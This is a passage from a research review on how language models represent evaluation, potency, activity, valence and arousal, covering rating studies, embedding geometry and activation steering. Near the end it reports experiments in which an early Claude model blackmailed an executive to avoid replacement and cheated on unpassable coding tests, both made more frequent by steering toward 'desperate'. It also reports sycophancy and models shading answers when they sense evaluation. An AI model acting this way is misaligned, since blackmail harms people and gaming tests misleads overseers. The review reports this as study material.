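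Most of the agreement comes from the contrast between friends and murderers. Among the three words in the middle, "neighbour", "boss" and "clerk", the correlation is −0.19. Attitude research often concerns words like these, and a correlation across a whole dictionary is weak evidence that a model rates them correctly.

Real errors can be just as large. In *REGARD* (2026), two language models and human annotators rated texts that other models had written on Russian-language topics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models gave a text about Tajikistan's 1992 elections an average dominance of 0.10, while people gave it 0.80. The models' ratings apparently reflected the language of crisis in the text, whereas people read it as a text about power. The models gave a text about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan a valence score of 0.90, while people, who noticed ambivalence beneath the diplomatic phrasing, gave it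 0.43.

Part of the extremeness may come from asking about one item at a time. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). They fitted curves of the form

rating = β·*x*^ρ

where *x* is the amount of money. If ρ is 1, ratings grow in proportion to the money, and if it is near 0, any win at all gets almost the same rating. When each sum had its own prompt, ρ lay between 0.01 and 0.37 for all nine of the assistant models they tested. At 0.2, a £10 win feels only 1.6 times as good as a £1 win. But when GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the sums in one prompt, ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so that £10 was worth seven to ten times as much as £1.

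If ratings of words follow the same pattern as ratings of sums of money, a model that rates pleasant things one at a time will tend to put them all near the top of the scale. People who fill in a semantic differential rate many concepts in a row and can adjust their ratings as they go. Showing a model many words at once might therefore make its ratings less extreme, but each word's rating would then depend on the other words in the list.

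The second fault that Combs and colleagues found, the distorted relations between dimensions, can also occur when a model's scores correlate highly with people's ratings. Suppose that evaluation (*E*) and potency (*P*) are unrelated in people's ratings and have the same spread, and that a model's potency score is *P* + 0.5*E*. This score correlates with people's potency ratings at 1/√1.25 = 0.89, but it also correlates with their evaluation ratings at 0.5/√1.25 = 0.45 instead of 0. The model will overrate the strength of good things, such as babies, and underrate that of bad things, such as tyrants. Checking each dimension separately can't reveal this problem, so a researcher also has to compare the correlations between dimensions in the model's scores with those in people's ratings.

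### Language and culture

The results for French and German are harder to interpret than those for English, because people in different countries agree about most words. Heise (2014), in *Cultural variations in sentiments*, analysed ratings from 17 cultures in Osgood's project and found that the cultures differed little on most concepts, compared with the large differences between concepts. A model that repeated American ratings for German words would therefore still correlate well with Germans' ratings. A stricter test is whether the model reproduces the differences between the two countries. For example, if Germans rate a word lower on potency than Americans do, the model should rate it lower in German than in English.

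The language of the prompt changes models' answers. *AIPsychoBench* gave models the same psychological questionnaires in several languages. Scores on how far a person's self-worth depends on God's love were higher in Arabic than in English by 20.2 percent of the scale. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses to culturally anchored mental health attitudes* gave models the same information in English and in Chinese, and the English prompts led them to judge a friend's depression as more severe and to recommend a therapist more often. This difference also appears among people. Such shifts may reflect real cultural knowledge, but faulty translation can also produce them.

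Newer models' ratings do not necessarily match those of any culture. *Cultura Ignota* (2026) compares EPA ratings that ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini gave in 2026 with human ratings from North America, Asia, Africa and Europe. It finds that the models' ratings differ from all of the human ones. Some of the gap could come from changes in people's views, because the human ratings date from 1980 to 2015. A tendency to give extreme ratings could also look like a cultural difference, depending on how one measures the gap.

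### Stability across repetitions and wordings

Models usually give consistent ratings when the question is easy. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), 34 models rated twelve descriptions of people three times each. Their average reliability was 0.965 out of a maximum of 1. The models also ranked the twelve people almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.951 between pairs of models, though some gave higher ratings overall than others. The study used deliberately attractive, mixed and unattractive descriptions, so high agreement is not surprising.

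Single words leave more room for disagreement. Kriegmair and Wulff's ten models included Qwen3, Gemma 3, Mistral Small and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and each rated every word five times on fourteen scales. The researchers split each rating into

rating = overall mean + word + model + (word × model) + noise

"Word" is how far all the models together rate a word above or below the mean, and "model" is one model's tendency to give high or low numbers to everything. The interaction, word × model, is how far a model consistently rates a particular word above or below the rating expected from the mean and these two effects. If the overall mean is 5, the models together rate "storm" 2 points higher, and one model adds 0.5 to everything, that model's expected rating for "storm" is 7.5. If it averages 6.5 instead, the interaction is −1.

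On average, the models' consensus about words explained 32.1 percent of the variance and the interaction between model and word explained 16.9 percent, which leaves about half for the models' general leanings and noise. The interaction explained 4.8 percent for valence but 22.6 percent for arousal, so the models' ratings differed little on which words are pleasant and much more on which are exciting. Some of the figure for arousal may be an artefact, because the scale in the prompt ran from 1 for excited to 9 for calm. If a model sometimes used 9 for excited, its errors would be counted as disagreement about particular words.

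Repeating a prompt can't show how its wording affects the responses. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), a study of attitudes toward a way of speaking that mixes Dutch with other languages, used a more thorough design. Its rating task combined two language varieties, six attributes and eight versions of the instructions into 96 prompts. The study ran each prompt five times and added versions in which the model had to answer as a member of the group or as an outsider, for a total of 1,440 responses per model.

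A model's ratings can also change too little when the meaning of an item changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports an experiment that used moral scenarios models and people had rated almost identically, and made small wording changes that altered what happened in them. People's ratings of the old and new versions correlated at only 0.54, while those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed much less. A stable score can therefore mean that a model is responding to a familiar scenario and missing the detail that changed.

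### Socially desirable answers

Models, like people, often give answers that make them look good. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied how many items of a personality test a model saw at once. When there were enough items to make the purpose clear, models described themselves in more desirable terms, such as more extraverted. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, found a similar shift on medical questionnaires. When the models could tell that they were being evaluated, their average scores for depression and anxiety fell by up to 11.9 points.

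Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how much models can distort such answers to look good. They gave nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families descriptions of 50 invented people and had them answer a personality test as each person, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, scores for all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly in the desirable direction. When the models instead had to choose which of two equally desirable statements was more accurate, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. Answers in this second version matched the invented personalities somewhat less well, though there were also half as many of them. The experiment doesn't show how much models distort their answers unprompted, because they were told to make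 a good impression.

This forced-choice remedy works better for potency and activity than for evaluation. A researcher can pick two adjectives that are about equally flattering, such as "powerful" and "lively", and ask which describes a group better. But evaluation is largely a matter of desirability, so a forced choice between "good" and "bad" leaves the desirable answer as obvious as before.

Weeber and colleagues studied models' unprompted answers. In one experiment, about 500 Germans and eleven models rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be, as landlords, to invite various applicants to view a flat. The descriptions varied many details at once, which makes people less guarded by hiding the study's purpose. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men. The table shows the corresponding difference for five models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a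 model to follow requests. The last two columns give scores for gender identity on BBQ, a set of questions that ask which of two people did something when the text does not say. Positive BBQ scores mean stereotyped answers.

| Model | Trans women, before | Trans women, after | BBQ, before | BBQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.17 | +0.15 | 2.3 | 15.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | +0.08 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
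| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.18 | +0.05 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.06 | 0.00 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.04 | 0.00 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

Weeber and colleagues conclude that words such as "trans" trigger favourable answers that the models learned in training, while the stereotypes persist in other tasks. Llama 8B fits this account well, because after tuning it favours trans women as tenants but gives more stereotyped answers on BBQ. The two Qwen models don't fit it, because tuning brought both of their scores close to zero. Mistral already favoured trans women before tuning. BBQ questions also name the groups, so the contrast may be due more to the difference between rating one person and choosing between two. The Llama 8B and Mistral results still show that a favourable rating of a group does not guarantee favourable treatment in another task.

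### Whose attitude the rating expresses

If a chatbot gives "nurse" a high rating on evaluation, the rating may reflect a disposition to treat nurses favourably in other tasks too, knowledge of how people would rate nurses, or a habit of saying pleasant things about everyone. The prompts in this research often make it plausible that the model is reporting how people would rate the word. Kriegmair and Wulff's prompts usually tell the model that it is taking part in a psychology experiment. *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, a study of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, gives the models the role of a native English speaker. Sociologists who need a cheap dictionary want this knowledge of human ratings, but it gets in the way of studying the model's own attitudes.

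A model's training data may even include the human ratings. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) compares GPT models' ratings of metaphors with people's, and marks the datasets that were online before the models' training data ended in October 2023. Widely used valence ratings have been public since 2013. Researchers can avoid the problem by using words that people rated only after a model's training, or invented groups like the Wallonians.

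To separate a model's own views from its knowledge of other people's, a researcher can ask how it rates nurses, how the average American would rate them, and how the average person in China would. If the model's "own" rating matches the American one for every word, the ratings provide no evidence of a separate view, though the model could still have one that it learned from the same American texts. Where the two ratings differ, the model is at least doing more than reporting American opinion.

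If training has shaped how a model answers, its ratings of the same word should change when the pressure to look good changes. A researcher can test this by asking for both honest and flattering answers, presenting one question or many, or comparing a model before and after instruction tuning. Swapping the poles of the scale can reveal a preference for high numbers. Some odd patterns do not come from tuning, however. Marks and Vollberg found that models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, including a Llama model with 405 billion parameters that had received no instruction tuning.

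Showing that a rating reflects a disposition requires evidence from what the model does in other tasks, however the question is worded. Marks and Vollberg also had their models choose between gambles and certain sums. In these choices, the models' preference for gains largely disappeared. The feelings they had reported when asked in the first person were consistent, but did not reliably explain the choices better than the amounts of money did.

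## The three dimensions in the token embedding matrix

A model's answer to a rating question depends partly on how its developers trained it to answer. Researchers can get around this by measuring associations in the model's vectors, and the token embedding matrix is the simplest place to start. The matrix has one fixed vector per token, so methods developed for word embeddings also work on it, but unlike a word embedding, it is part of a working language model.

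Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether the matrix contains evaluation, potency and activity. Their main models were three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They repeated the analysis on three Llama 3 and three Qwen 2.5 models, the largest of which has 72 billion parameters. The method requires public weights, which rules out the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

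### Projections and human ratings

The human ratings came from a survey in Boutyline's earlier work with Johnston on choosing antonyms, in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on 40 scales. Each person saw only some of the combinations, and about 24 people rated each word on each scale. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped 59 words that the models split into several tokens, because such words have no single vector. They also dropped twelve scales that nearly duplicated another scale, had ratings that varied too much (liberal–conservative), or had too few usable antonyms (deserving–undeserving). This left 301 words and 28 scales.

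Each scale has an axis built from ten pairs of antonyms. The axis is the average of the differences between the two vectors in each pair, with every difference first scaled to length 1 so that pairs whose vectors lie farther apart don't count more. A word's score on the scale is the cosine between its vector and the axis.

These scores correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7 across the 28 scales. Kozlowski and colleagues call this a strong correspondence, given how noisy such ratings are. That description fits the best scales, where the scores account for about half the variance in the ratings. On the worst scales they account for about 9 percent, so a word's score is a poor guide to how people rate it.

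The survey and the model match more closely in how the scales correlate than in the scores themselves. People who call something soft, for example, also tend to call it kind. Kozlowski and colleagues calculated the correlations for all 378 pairs of the 28 scales, once from the survey and once from the vectors of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the two sets agreed at 0.82. This can be higher than the agreement on any single scale because each correlation uses all 301 words, so errors in the scores of individual words partly cancel.

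The result could still depend on the choice of words. If a list contains many things that are both soft and kind, the two scores will correlate even when the axes are at right angles. Kozlowski and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with every token in Gemma's vocabulary, which gave 0.73, and then compared the axes directly. The cosines between axes correlated with the survey's correlations at 0.76. Many pairs of axes had cosines below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. These larger values are well above chance, since two random directions in a space of a thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. The matrix has enough dimensions to keep all 28 axes nearly orthogonal, but training did not produce that arrangement.

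### Why separating the axes makes the scores worse

Overlapping axes make it harder to change one property of a word without changing the others. Park, Choe and Veitch had proposed a remedy called whitening, which rescales the space so that words vary equally in all directions and no two directions are correlated. But when Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the vectors first, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20 percent.

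An invented example shows why. Suppose each word has only two numbers, one for kindness and one for goodness, with equal spread and a correlation of 0.8. After whitening, a word's score on the kindness axis is proportional to

kindness − 0.8 × goodness

A nurse with 2 on both kindness and goodness now gets 0.4, while a clown with 1 on kindness and 0 on goodness gets 1. The clown now ranks above the nurse because the new score measures how much kinder something is than its goodness would suggest. People don't subtract goodness when they rate kindness. In this example, the new scores correlate with the old ones at only 0.6. Gemma's axes overlap much less, so the loss should be smaller.

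Kozlowski and colleagues give essentially this explanation, that people's judgments on different scales share variance and that whitening removes this shared variance. Whitening may also contribute by magnifying the directions in which words hardly vary, along with any noise in them.

### The three components

Kozlowski and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, which finds the combination of the 28 scores on which the words differ most, then the combination that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. The first three components captured between 40 and 55 percent of the variance in the models' scores. If the scales were unrelated, three components would capture about 11 percent. Chance correlations among 301 words would raise that figure somewhat, but not close to 40 percent. The first three components of the survey ratings captured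 a larger share of the variance than those of the models' scores.

The first component is clearly evaluation in both the survey and Gemma. Bad–good contributes most to it in all three Gemma models. In the survey, the component runs from "fraud" and "thief" at one end to "graceful" and "peace" at the other.

The third component is roughly activity. In the survey it runs from "plain", "chair" and "box" to "tornado", "child" and "puppies". In Gemma the scales excited–calm and fast–slow contribute heavily to it, and the extreme words include "calm" and "slow" at one end and "rapid" and "danger" at the other.

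The survey and Gemma do not match on potency. The survey's second component runs from "lazy" and "soft" to "sword" and "army", which looks like a contrast between weakness and power. Gemma's second component draws most on the pairs blank–colourful and bland–savoury, and runs from "plain", "slow" and "base" to "spicy", "fiery" and "charming". Kozlowski and colleagues call it vibrancy. Anyone who used it to measure potency would be measuring how vivid a word is, and could easily rank a vivid word above a powerful one.

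The choice of scales cannot fully explain the difference, because people rated the words on the same 28 scales. Part of the explanation is that the human ratings also mix potency and activity. The scales that contribute most to the survey's second component are passive–active and slow–fast, and Osgood's team had found a similar mixture for social objects. Another likely reason is that the axes capture some scales better than others. The components reflect whatever varies most among the vectors, and an axis that captures its scale badly adds mostly noise. Strong and weak things appear in similar contexts, while bland and savoury things are nearly all food, which may make vividness easier to learn from text than strength. For now, an axis built from antonyms such as strong and weak, and checked against human ratings, is a better source of potency scores than the second component.

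The Llama and Qwen models showed similar but somewhat weaker relationships. Evaluation also seems to be the most stable dimension across languages. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) fits valence and arousal directions separately in each language, then compares them in a shared space. The valence directions largely coincide, while the arousal directions differ more between languages.

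### Moving a word along an axis

A correlation between vectors and ratings does not show that the model uses a word's position on an axis. To test whether it does, Kozlowski and colleagues changed the vectors and observed the model's answers.

They measured the answers with a forced choice between antonyms. For example, the prompt asks whether the model associates "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel". It also supplies the start of the answer, so that one of the two adjectives should come next. The score is

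*p*(kind) / (*p*(kind) + *p*(cruel))

where each *p* is the probability the model gives to that word. Probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 give a score of 0.75. Kozlowski and colleagues averaged this over ten pairs of antonyms per scale and both orders of the two words.

A forced choice avoids some problems of prompted ratings, such as a preference for high numbers, and it leaves no neutral midpoint. But it measures how sure the model is rather than how strong the association is. A model that is certain winter is slightly cruel gets the same low score as one that is certain winter is extremely cruel. The score also ignores the probability of all other words, so probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 also give 0.75.

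After collecting these baseline scores, the researchers shifted each word's vector along one axis and asked the model about all the other scales. For example, they might move "winter" toward "beautiful" on the beautiful–ugly axis and then ask whether winter is kind or cruel. The shift was 0.35 times the length of the word's vector. In preliminary tests, the model's output stayed coherent and the word kept its basic meaning at this size. After each shift, they rescaled the vector to its original length.

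The expected side effect follows from the geometry. Let **w** be the word's vector, **d**₁ the axis along which it moves and **d**₂ the axis of the other scale, all of length 1. Let *c* be the cosine between the two axes. After a shift of size *s*, the word's score on the other scale is

(**w**·**d**₂ + *s*·*c*) / ‖**w** + *s*·**d**₁‖

The first term in the numerator is the word's original score. The second is the side effect, which grows in proportion to *c*. The denominator is the new length, which the rescaling divides by.

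A word orthogonal to both axes scores 0 on each. If it is shifted by 0.35 along one axis, and the cosine between the axes is 0.3, the numerator of its score on the other axis becomes 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105. The shift is at right angles to the word's vector, so by Pythagoras the new length is √(1 + 0.35²) = 1.059. The word's score rises to 0.35 / 1.059 = 0.33 on the axis along which it moved, and to 0.105 / 1.059, or about 0.10, on the other. The side effect is therefore 0.3 times the intended effect, which equals the cosine between the axes. A cosine of 0 would give no side effect for this word, and a cosine of −0.3 would lower its score on the other axis to −0.10.

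Rescaling also slightly lowers the score of a word that started at 0.40 on the other scale, to 0.38, even if the two axes are orthogonal.

This rule is arithmetic and holds in any vector space. The experiment tests whether the model's answers also follow it after the altered vector has passed through every layer, and on average they do. In all three Gemma models, the change in the answers grew roughly in line with the cosine between the axes. The effects were largest in the smallest model, where the most closely aligned pairs of scales had side effects averaging 10 percentage points. The relationship was weaker in Llama and Qwen.

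The experiment shows that a word's position in the matrix affects what the model later says about it. It is less clear whether the overlap between the axes causes the side effects, as Kozlowski and colleagues suggest. The shift may instead lead the model to treat winter as beautiful, and later layers may have learned that beautiful things tend to be kind. If so, writing "beautiful winter" in the prompt might change the answer in the same way. Both explanations predict larger side effects for larger cosines, because the axes that overlap most represent scales that people also associate with each other. One could compare the explanations by checking whether the shift has side effects that adding "beautiful" does not.

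Scores on different scales are not separate pieces of evidence. If a group scores low on kindness, honesty and beauty, the researcher may have measured the same low evaluation three times.

### Aligned directions in later layers

Related concepts also share directions in hidden states. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as compassion and cruelty, from stories written to illustrate each side. They sorted the vectors into families of similar concepts. In the 15 families they describe, the average cosine between members ranged from about 0.35 to 0.76, compared with about 0.07 for random sets. The sorting used cosines from Qwen3-8B alone, which partly explains the high values in that model. But the same families had similar cosines in a Llama and a Gemma model, which suggests that the overlaps reflect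 the concepts rather than one model's training.

In these layers, however, the cosine predicts side effects poorly. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward behaviours such as thoroughness and measured the effect on 67 behaviours. The cosine between steering directions explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several alternative similarity measures explained only 23 percent.

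Part of the problem is that the cosine is symmetric, while side effects often are not, so a single value for a pair of behaviours cannot predict the effects in both directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In between 18 and 26 percent of the pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs.

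Ong and colleagues also found that whitening improved predictions of side effects for their two Gemma models but not for Qwen. This improvement is compatible with the 20 percent loss in the token embedding matrix, which was measured by agreement with human ratings. A transformation can make side effects more predictable while making the scores less like those ratings.

### Power, danger and structure

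All of this assumes that evaluation, potency and activity are the right dimensions to look for. In *Ousiometrics*, Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2026) argue that power, danger and structure fit English words better.

A reanalysis of a lexicon of 20,006 English words and phrases found that their ratings for valence, arousal and dominance are not independent. Valence and dominance correlate at 0.49, arousal and dominance at 0.30, and valence and arousal at −0.27. The raters had seen four words at a time and picked the highest and the lowest on one dimension.

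Dodds and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a method similar to principal component analysis, to find three uncorrelated dimensions in the same data. They named each dimension based on the words at its extremes. The table shows how much each original rating contributes to each new dimension.

| | Valence | Arousal | Dominance | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness | 0.86 | −0.15 | 0.48 | 55.6% |
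| Aggression | −0.16 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Structure | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.69 | 9.1% |

The goodness and aggression dimensions together explain 91 percent of the variance. The small third dimension runs from rigid, organised things such as "stone" and "protocol" to loose ones such as "confetti" and "popcorn". Dominance contributes substantially to all three rather than having its own dimension.

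Dodds and colleagues then turned the first two axes by 45 degrees:

power = (goodness + aggression) / √2

danger = (aggression − goodness) / √2

Powerful things are both good and aggressive on this scheme, and dangerous things are both bad and aggressive. Here are two of their words on both pairs of axes:

| | Goodness | Aggression | Power | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| success | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
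| murderer | −0.42 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.68 |

On the first pair of axes, "success" and "murderer" are about equally aggressive and differ only in goodness. On the second pair, "success" is powerful and neither safe nor dangerous, while "murderer" is dangerous and neither powerful nor weak. The distance between the two words in this plane is 1.00 with either pair of axes, even though the descriptions sound quite different.

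The same holds for any factor analysis. The predicted ratings are the product of the words' scores, **F**, and the scales' loadings, **L**. For any rotation **R**,

**F** **L** = (**F** **R**)(**R**⁻¹ **L**)

so one can rotate the scores, rotate the loadings to compensate, and predict exactly the same ratings. No measure of fit can therefore favour one set of axes in the plane over another.

Rotation splits the variance equally between the axes, so power and danger each explain (55.6 + 35.3) / 2, or about 45.5 percent. They are also correlated, at (35.3 − 55.6) / (35.3 + 55.6) = −0.22. Dodds and colleagues acknowledge the correlation as a drawback, and it is an awkward one because their case against VAD begins with its correlated dimensions.

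### Which part of the dispute is empirical

The plane can be described by goodness and aggression or by power and danger, and the choice is a matter of naming and convenience. The label for a single dimension is a little more constrained, because it should fit the words at both ends. In *Essence of meaning*, a post on the blog Language Log, Shackleton suggests that animacy might be a better label for the structure dimension. The words don't support this very well. Under that label, living things should be at the unstructured end, but "confetti" and "popcorn" are there, while "dictator" and "diplomat" are at the structured end.

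The correlations between the original ratings and the share of variance that a plane can capture are both empirical findings. Valence and dominance have a correlation of 0.49, and an earlier lexicon of nearly 14,000 words put it at 0.72. Some of this overlap may come from the raters' instructions, which described high dominance with words such as "influential" and "important", and low dominance with words such as "weak". Dodds and colleagues make a similar criticism of such descriptions.

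These data are too limited to support their conclusion that the activity dimension in EPA was an error. They analysed ratings of valence, arousal and dominance, which they treated as equivalent to EPA, and an analysis of three scales can only recombine those three. To avoid this, they recommend starting from 20 to 50 pairs of adjectives and deriving the dimensions from the ratings. The survey that Kozlowski and colleagues used has this design, with 28 scales. Its components look more like evaluation, potency and activity than like power, danger and structure, although they could also be rotated.

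Dodds and colleagues also have evidence from ratings of 2,000 fictional characters on 464 traits, a larger set of scales. Without rotation, the leading traits on the first dimension include lazy–diligent and incompetent–competent, those on the second include nice–naughty and kind–cruel, and those on the third include scheduled–spontaneous. Dodds and colleagues interpret these dimensions as power, danger and structure. A psychologist who studies stereotypes could equally interpret the first two as competence and warmth, with warmth reversed. The ratings also cover only fictional characters, so concept-scale interaction may have changed the dimensions.

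For their last argument, they weighted the lexicon by word frequency in seven bodies of English text, including Jane Austen's novels, Wikipedia and Twitter. In all seven, common words leaned toward safety, with no comparable lean toward power or weakness. Other researchers could check or refute this finding, though it covers only English, as a reader of Shackleton's post objected. The same words also lean toward the good and the gentle, and "safety" is a shorter description of the same fact, so the finding does not establish that danger is a more fundamental axis than goodness.

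Potency might lie in the space defined by Gemma's three main components, but in a different direction from the "vibrancy" component. A researcher could test this by predicting each word's score on a strong–weak axis from all three components together. If the predictions are good, potency is present and rotating the components would recover it. If they are poor, the three main dimensions of Gemma's matrix differ from Osgood's in substance, not just in name.

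## Valence, arousal and dominance in hidden states

Hidden states, unlike the vectors in the token embedding matrix, depend on context, so a direction in them can capture the mood of a whole passage. Most researchers who look for such directions use valence, arousal and dominance rather than evaluation, potency and activity. They also test whether a direction affects what a model writes and chooses, by adding it to the hidden states while the model runs.

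### Finding a direction from emotional passages

The usual method relies on averages. A researcher collects passages that express an emotion and others that express none, runs them all through the model, and records the hidden states at one layer. Subtracting the neutral average from the average for joyful passages gives a vector for joy. Here is an invented example with three numbers instead of thousands:

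| Passages | Average hidden state | Minus the neutral average |
|---|---|---|
| neutral | (2, 1, 4) | |
| joyful | (5, 2, 4) | (3, 1, 0) |
| angry | (0, 4, 4) | (−2, 3, 0) |
| sad | (0, 0, 4) | (−2, −1, 0) |

Subtracting the neutral average removes the third number, which might only reflect that all the passages are in English. The first number separates joy from anger and sadness, so it works as a valence axis. The second separates anger from sadness and works as an arousal axis. A new passage at (4, 3, 4) differs from the neutral average by (2, 2, 0), so it is pleasant and fairly intense.

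Real models don't store valence and arousal as separate numbers, so finding the axes takes another step. Sun, Yan and colleagues (*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, 2026) computed vectors for 27 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, using a public dataset of texts that people had labelled by emotion. They also asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal. They then reduced the vectors to their principal components and used ridge regression to find the combination of components that best predicted the ratings.

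In Llama, the first component correlated with valence at 0.89, while no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. Combining several components raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. A regression fitted to only 27 emotions can reach high values partly by chance, so ratings of other words are a better test. Sun and colleagues passed 44,728 English words through Llama one at a time, projected the hidden states onto the two axes, and compared the results with human ratings. At the best layers, the correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, so the valence axis explains about half the variance in valence ratings and the arousal axis about 5 percent of the variance in arousal ratings.

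Sun and colleagues argue that the difference arises because how exciting a word is depends on the situation, while its pleasantness is more stable. This can't be the whole explanation, because Plisiecki's regressions from word embeddings also used isolated words and reached 0.58 for arousal. Those regressions were trained on thousands of arousal ratings, whereas their arousal axis was fitted to 27 emotion words, so it may be a poor one. When Sun and colleagues refitted the axes to human ratings of the 27 words instead of the models' own, the valence axis hardly moved (its cosine with the original was above 0.90), but the arousal axis was less stable (above 0.65).

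Valence is also the main dimension when the calculation uses no human ratings. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic, which makes the model. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the hidden states for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main directions in which neutral texts vary. The first principal component of the resulting vectors correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66, across the 45 emotions for which they had human ratings.

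These two components account for 26 and 15 percent of the variance among the 171 emotions, so more than half of it lies outside the plane of valence and arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the plane surprising and expect that a simple embedding of the same stories might show it too. Its presence is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to chatbots. How the model uses these directions is more informative.

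### Steering the tone of a text

To steer a model, a researcher changes each hidden state **h** to

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

where **v** is the direction and α the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. Kozlowski and colleagues had moved the vector of a single word before the first layer, while steering in this sense acts on the hidden states of many tokens.

Sun and colleagues steered Llama while it continued stories and answered factual questions that had no emotional content. A separate model, trained to judge affect, scored the resulting texts on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how the scores changed from those of the unsteered texts.

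| Steering toward | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| intense | negligible | +0.50 |
| calm | negligible | −0.16 |

Valence steering worked in both directions, but it also raised arousal. Steering toward "pleasant" raised arousal about as much as steering toward "intense" did. Sun and colleagues link this to the same pattern in human ratings of words. Steering toward "calm" had little effect.

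Steering along the same axes affected sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's beliefs. On multiple-choice questions about politics that included the user's opinion, Llama agreed with the user 78 percent of the time. Lowering arousal reduced this to 61 percent, and raising arousal increased it to 84 percent. On philosophy questions, the range was only 65 to 71 percent. Valence had larger but less consistent effects. Steering toward unpleasant valence cut agreement on the political questions to 47 percent, but on a survey about language research, steering in either direction reduced agreement. Steering along random directions made almost no difference. Steering along the same axes also changed how often the models refused requests.

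The political results were measured at a strength of 0.30. Sun and colleagues report that Llama's mathematical ability was nearly unaffected up to 0.10 and its ability to follow instructions up to 0.20, so at 0.30 some of the change may come from a general loss of ability. The results with random directions are evidence against this only if those directions damage the model equally.

Results for Claude seem to contradict the finding that low arousal reduced sycophancy in Llama. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with individual emotion vectors in conversations where users made implausible claims, such as being able to predict the future by painting it. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher. Calm is low in arousal but also pleasant, and accepting a user's delusion is a different kind of agreement from picking the user's answer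 in a quiz. Nobody has run both tests on the same model, so it is too early to say that arousal in general makes models agreeable.

Two other experiments on Claude suggest that valence and arousal leave out something important. In one, the model plays an AI system at a company and learns from emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of trials. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 percent, while adding the same amount of "calm" reduced it to zero. Adding either "happy" or "sad" also made blackmail less common. Sadness and desperation are both unpleasant, so a valence score would not predict their opposite effects.

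In the other experiment, Claude had to write code for tests that no honest solution could pass. Moving from subtracting "desperate" to adding it raised the rate of cheating from about 5 to about 70 percent. In one example with "desperate" added, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of desperation, so a researcher judging its state from its tone would have missed the cause.

### Dominance

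Neither of these studies fits a dominance axis, although emotion research offers ratings for one. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) include dominance in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. To find features for each dimension, they gave Qwen3-8B pairs of prompts with the same task but different emotional labels. They kept the features whose activity changed most and did so consistently, then steered the model by raising or lowering them on a scale from −10 to 10.

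Moderate settings usually worked best. On multi-step agent tasks, a dominance setting of +3 raised the model's success rate by 28 percent compared with the neutral setting, and the best arousal and valence settings raised it by about 16 percent each. The researchers tried several settings per dimension and compared the best one with neutral, so some improvement would appear even if steering only added noise. They did run a control on a set of logic problems, where steering randomly chosen features caused 71 percent less variation in performance than steering the valence, arousal and dominance features.

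This check shows that the chosen features matter for the task, but not that they represent dominance. The study reports correlations with human ratings of 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal in Llama, but none for dominance. It also treats the three dimensions as independent, though it states in its conclusion that they are not strictly independent. Valence and dominance overlap in human ratings and in word embeddings, so a feature that responds to labels such as "confident" and "helpless" could represent either dimension. Dominance has the least evidence of the three in hidden states, as potency did in the token embedding matrix.

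### Emotion words or emotional meaning

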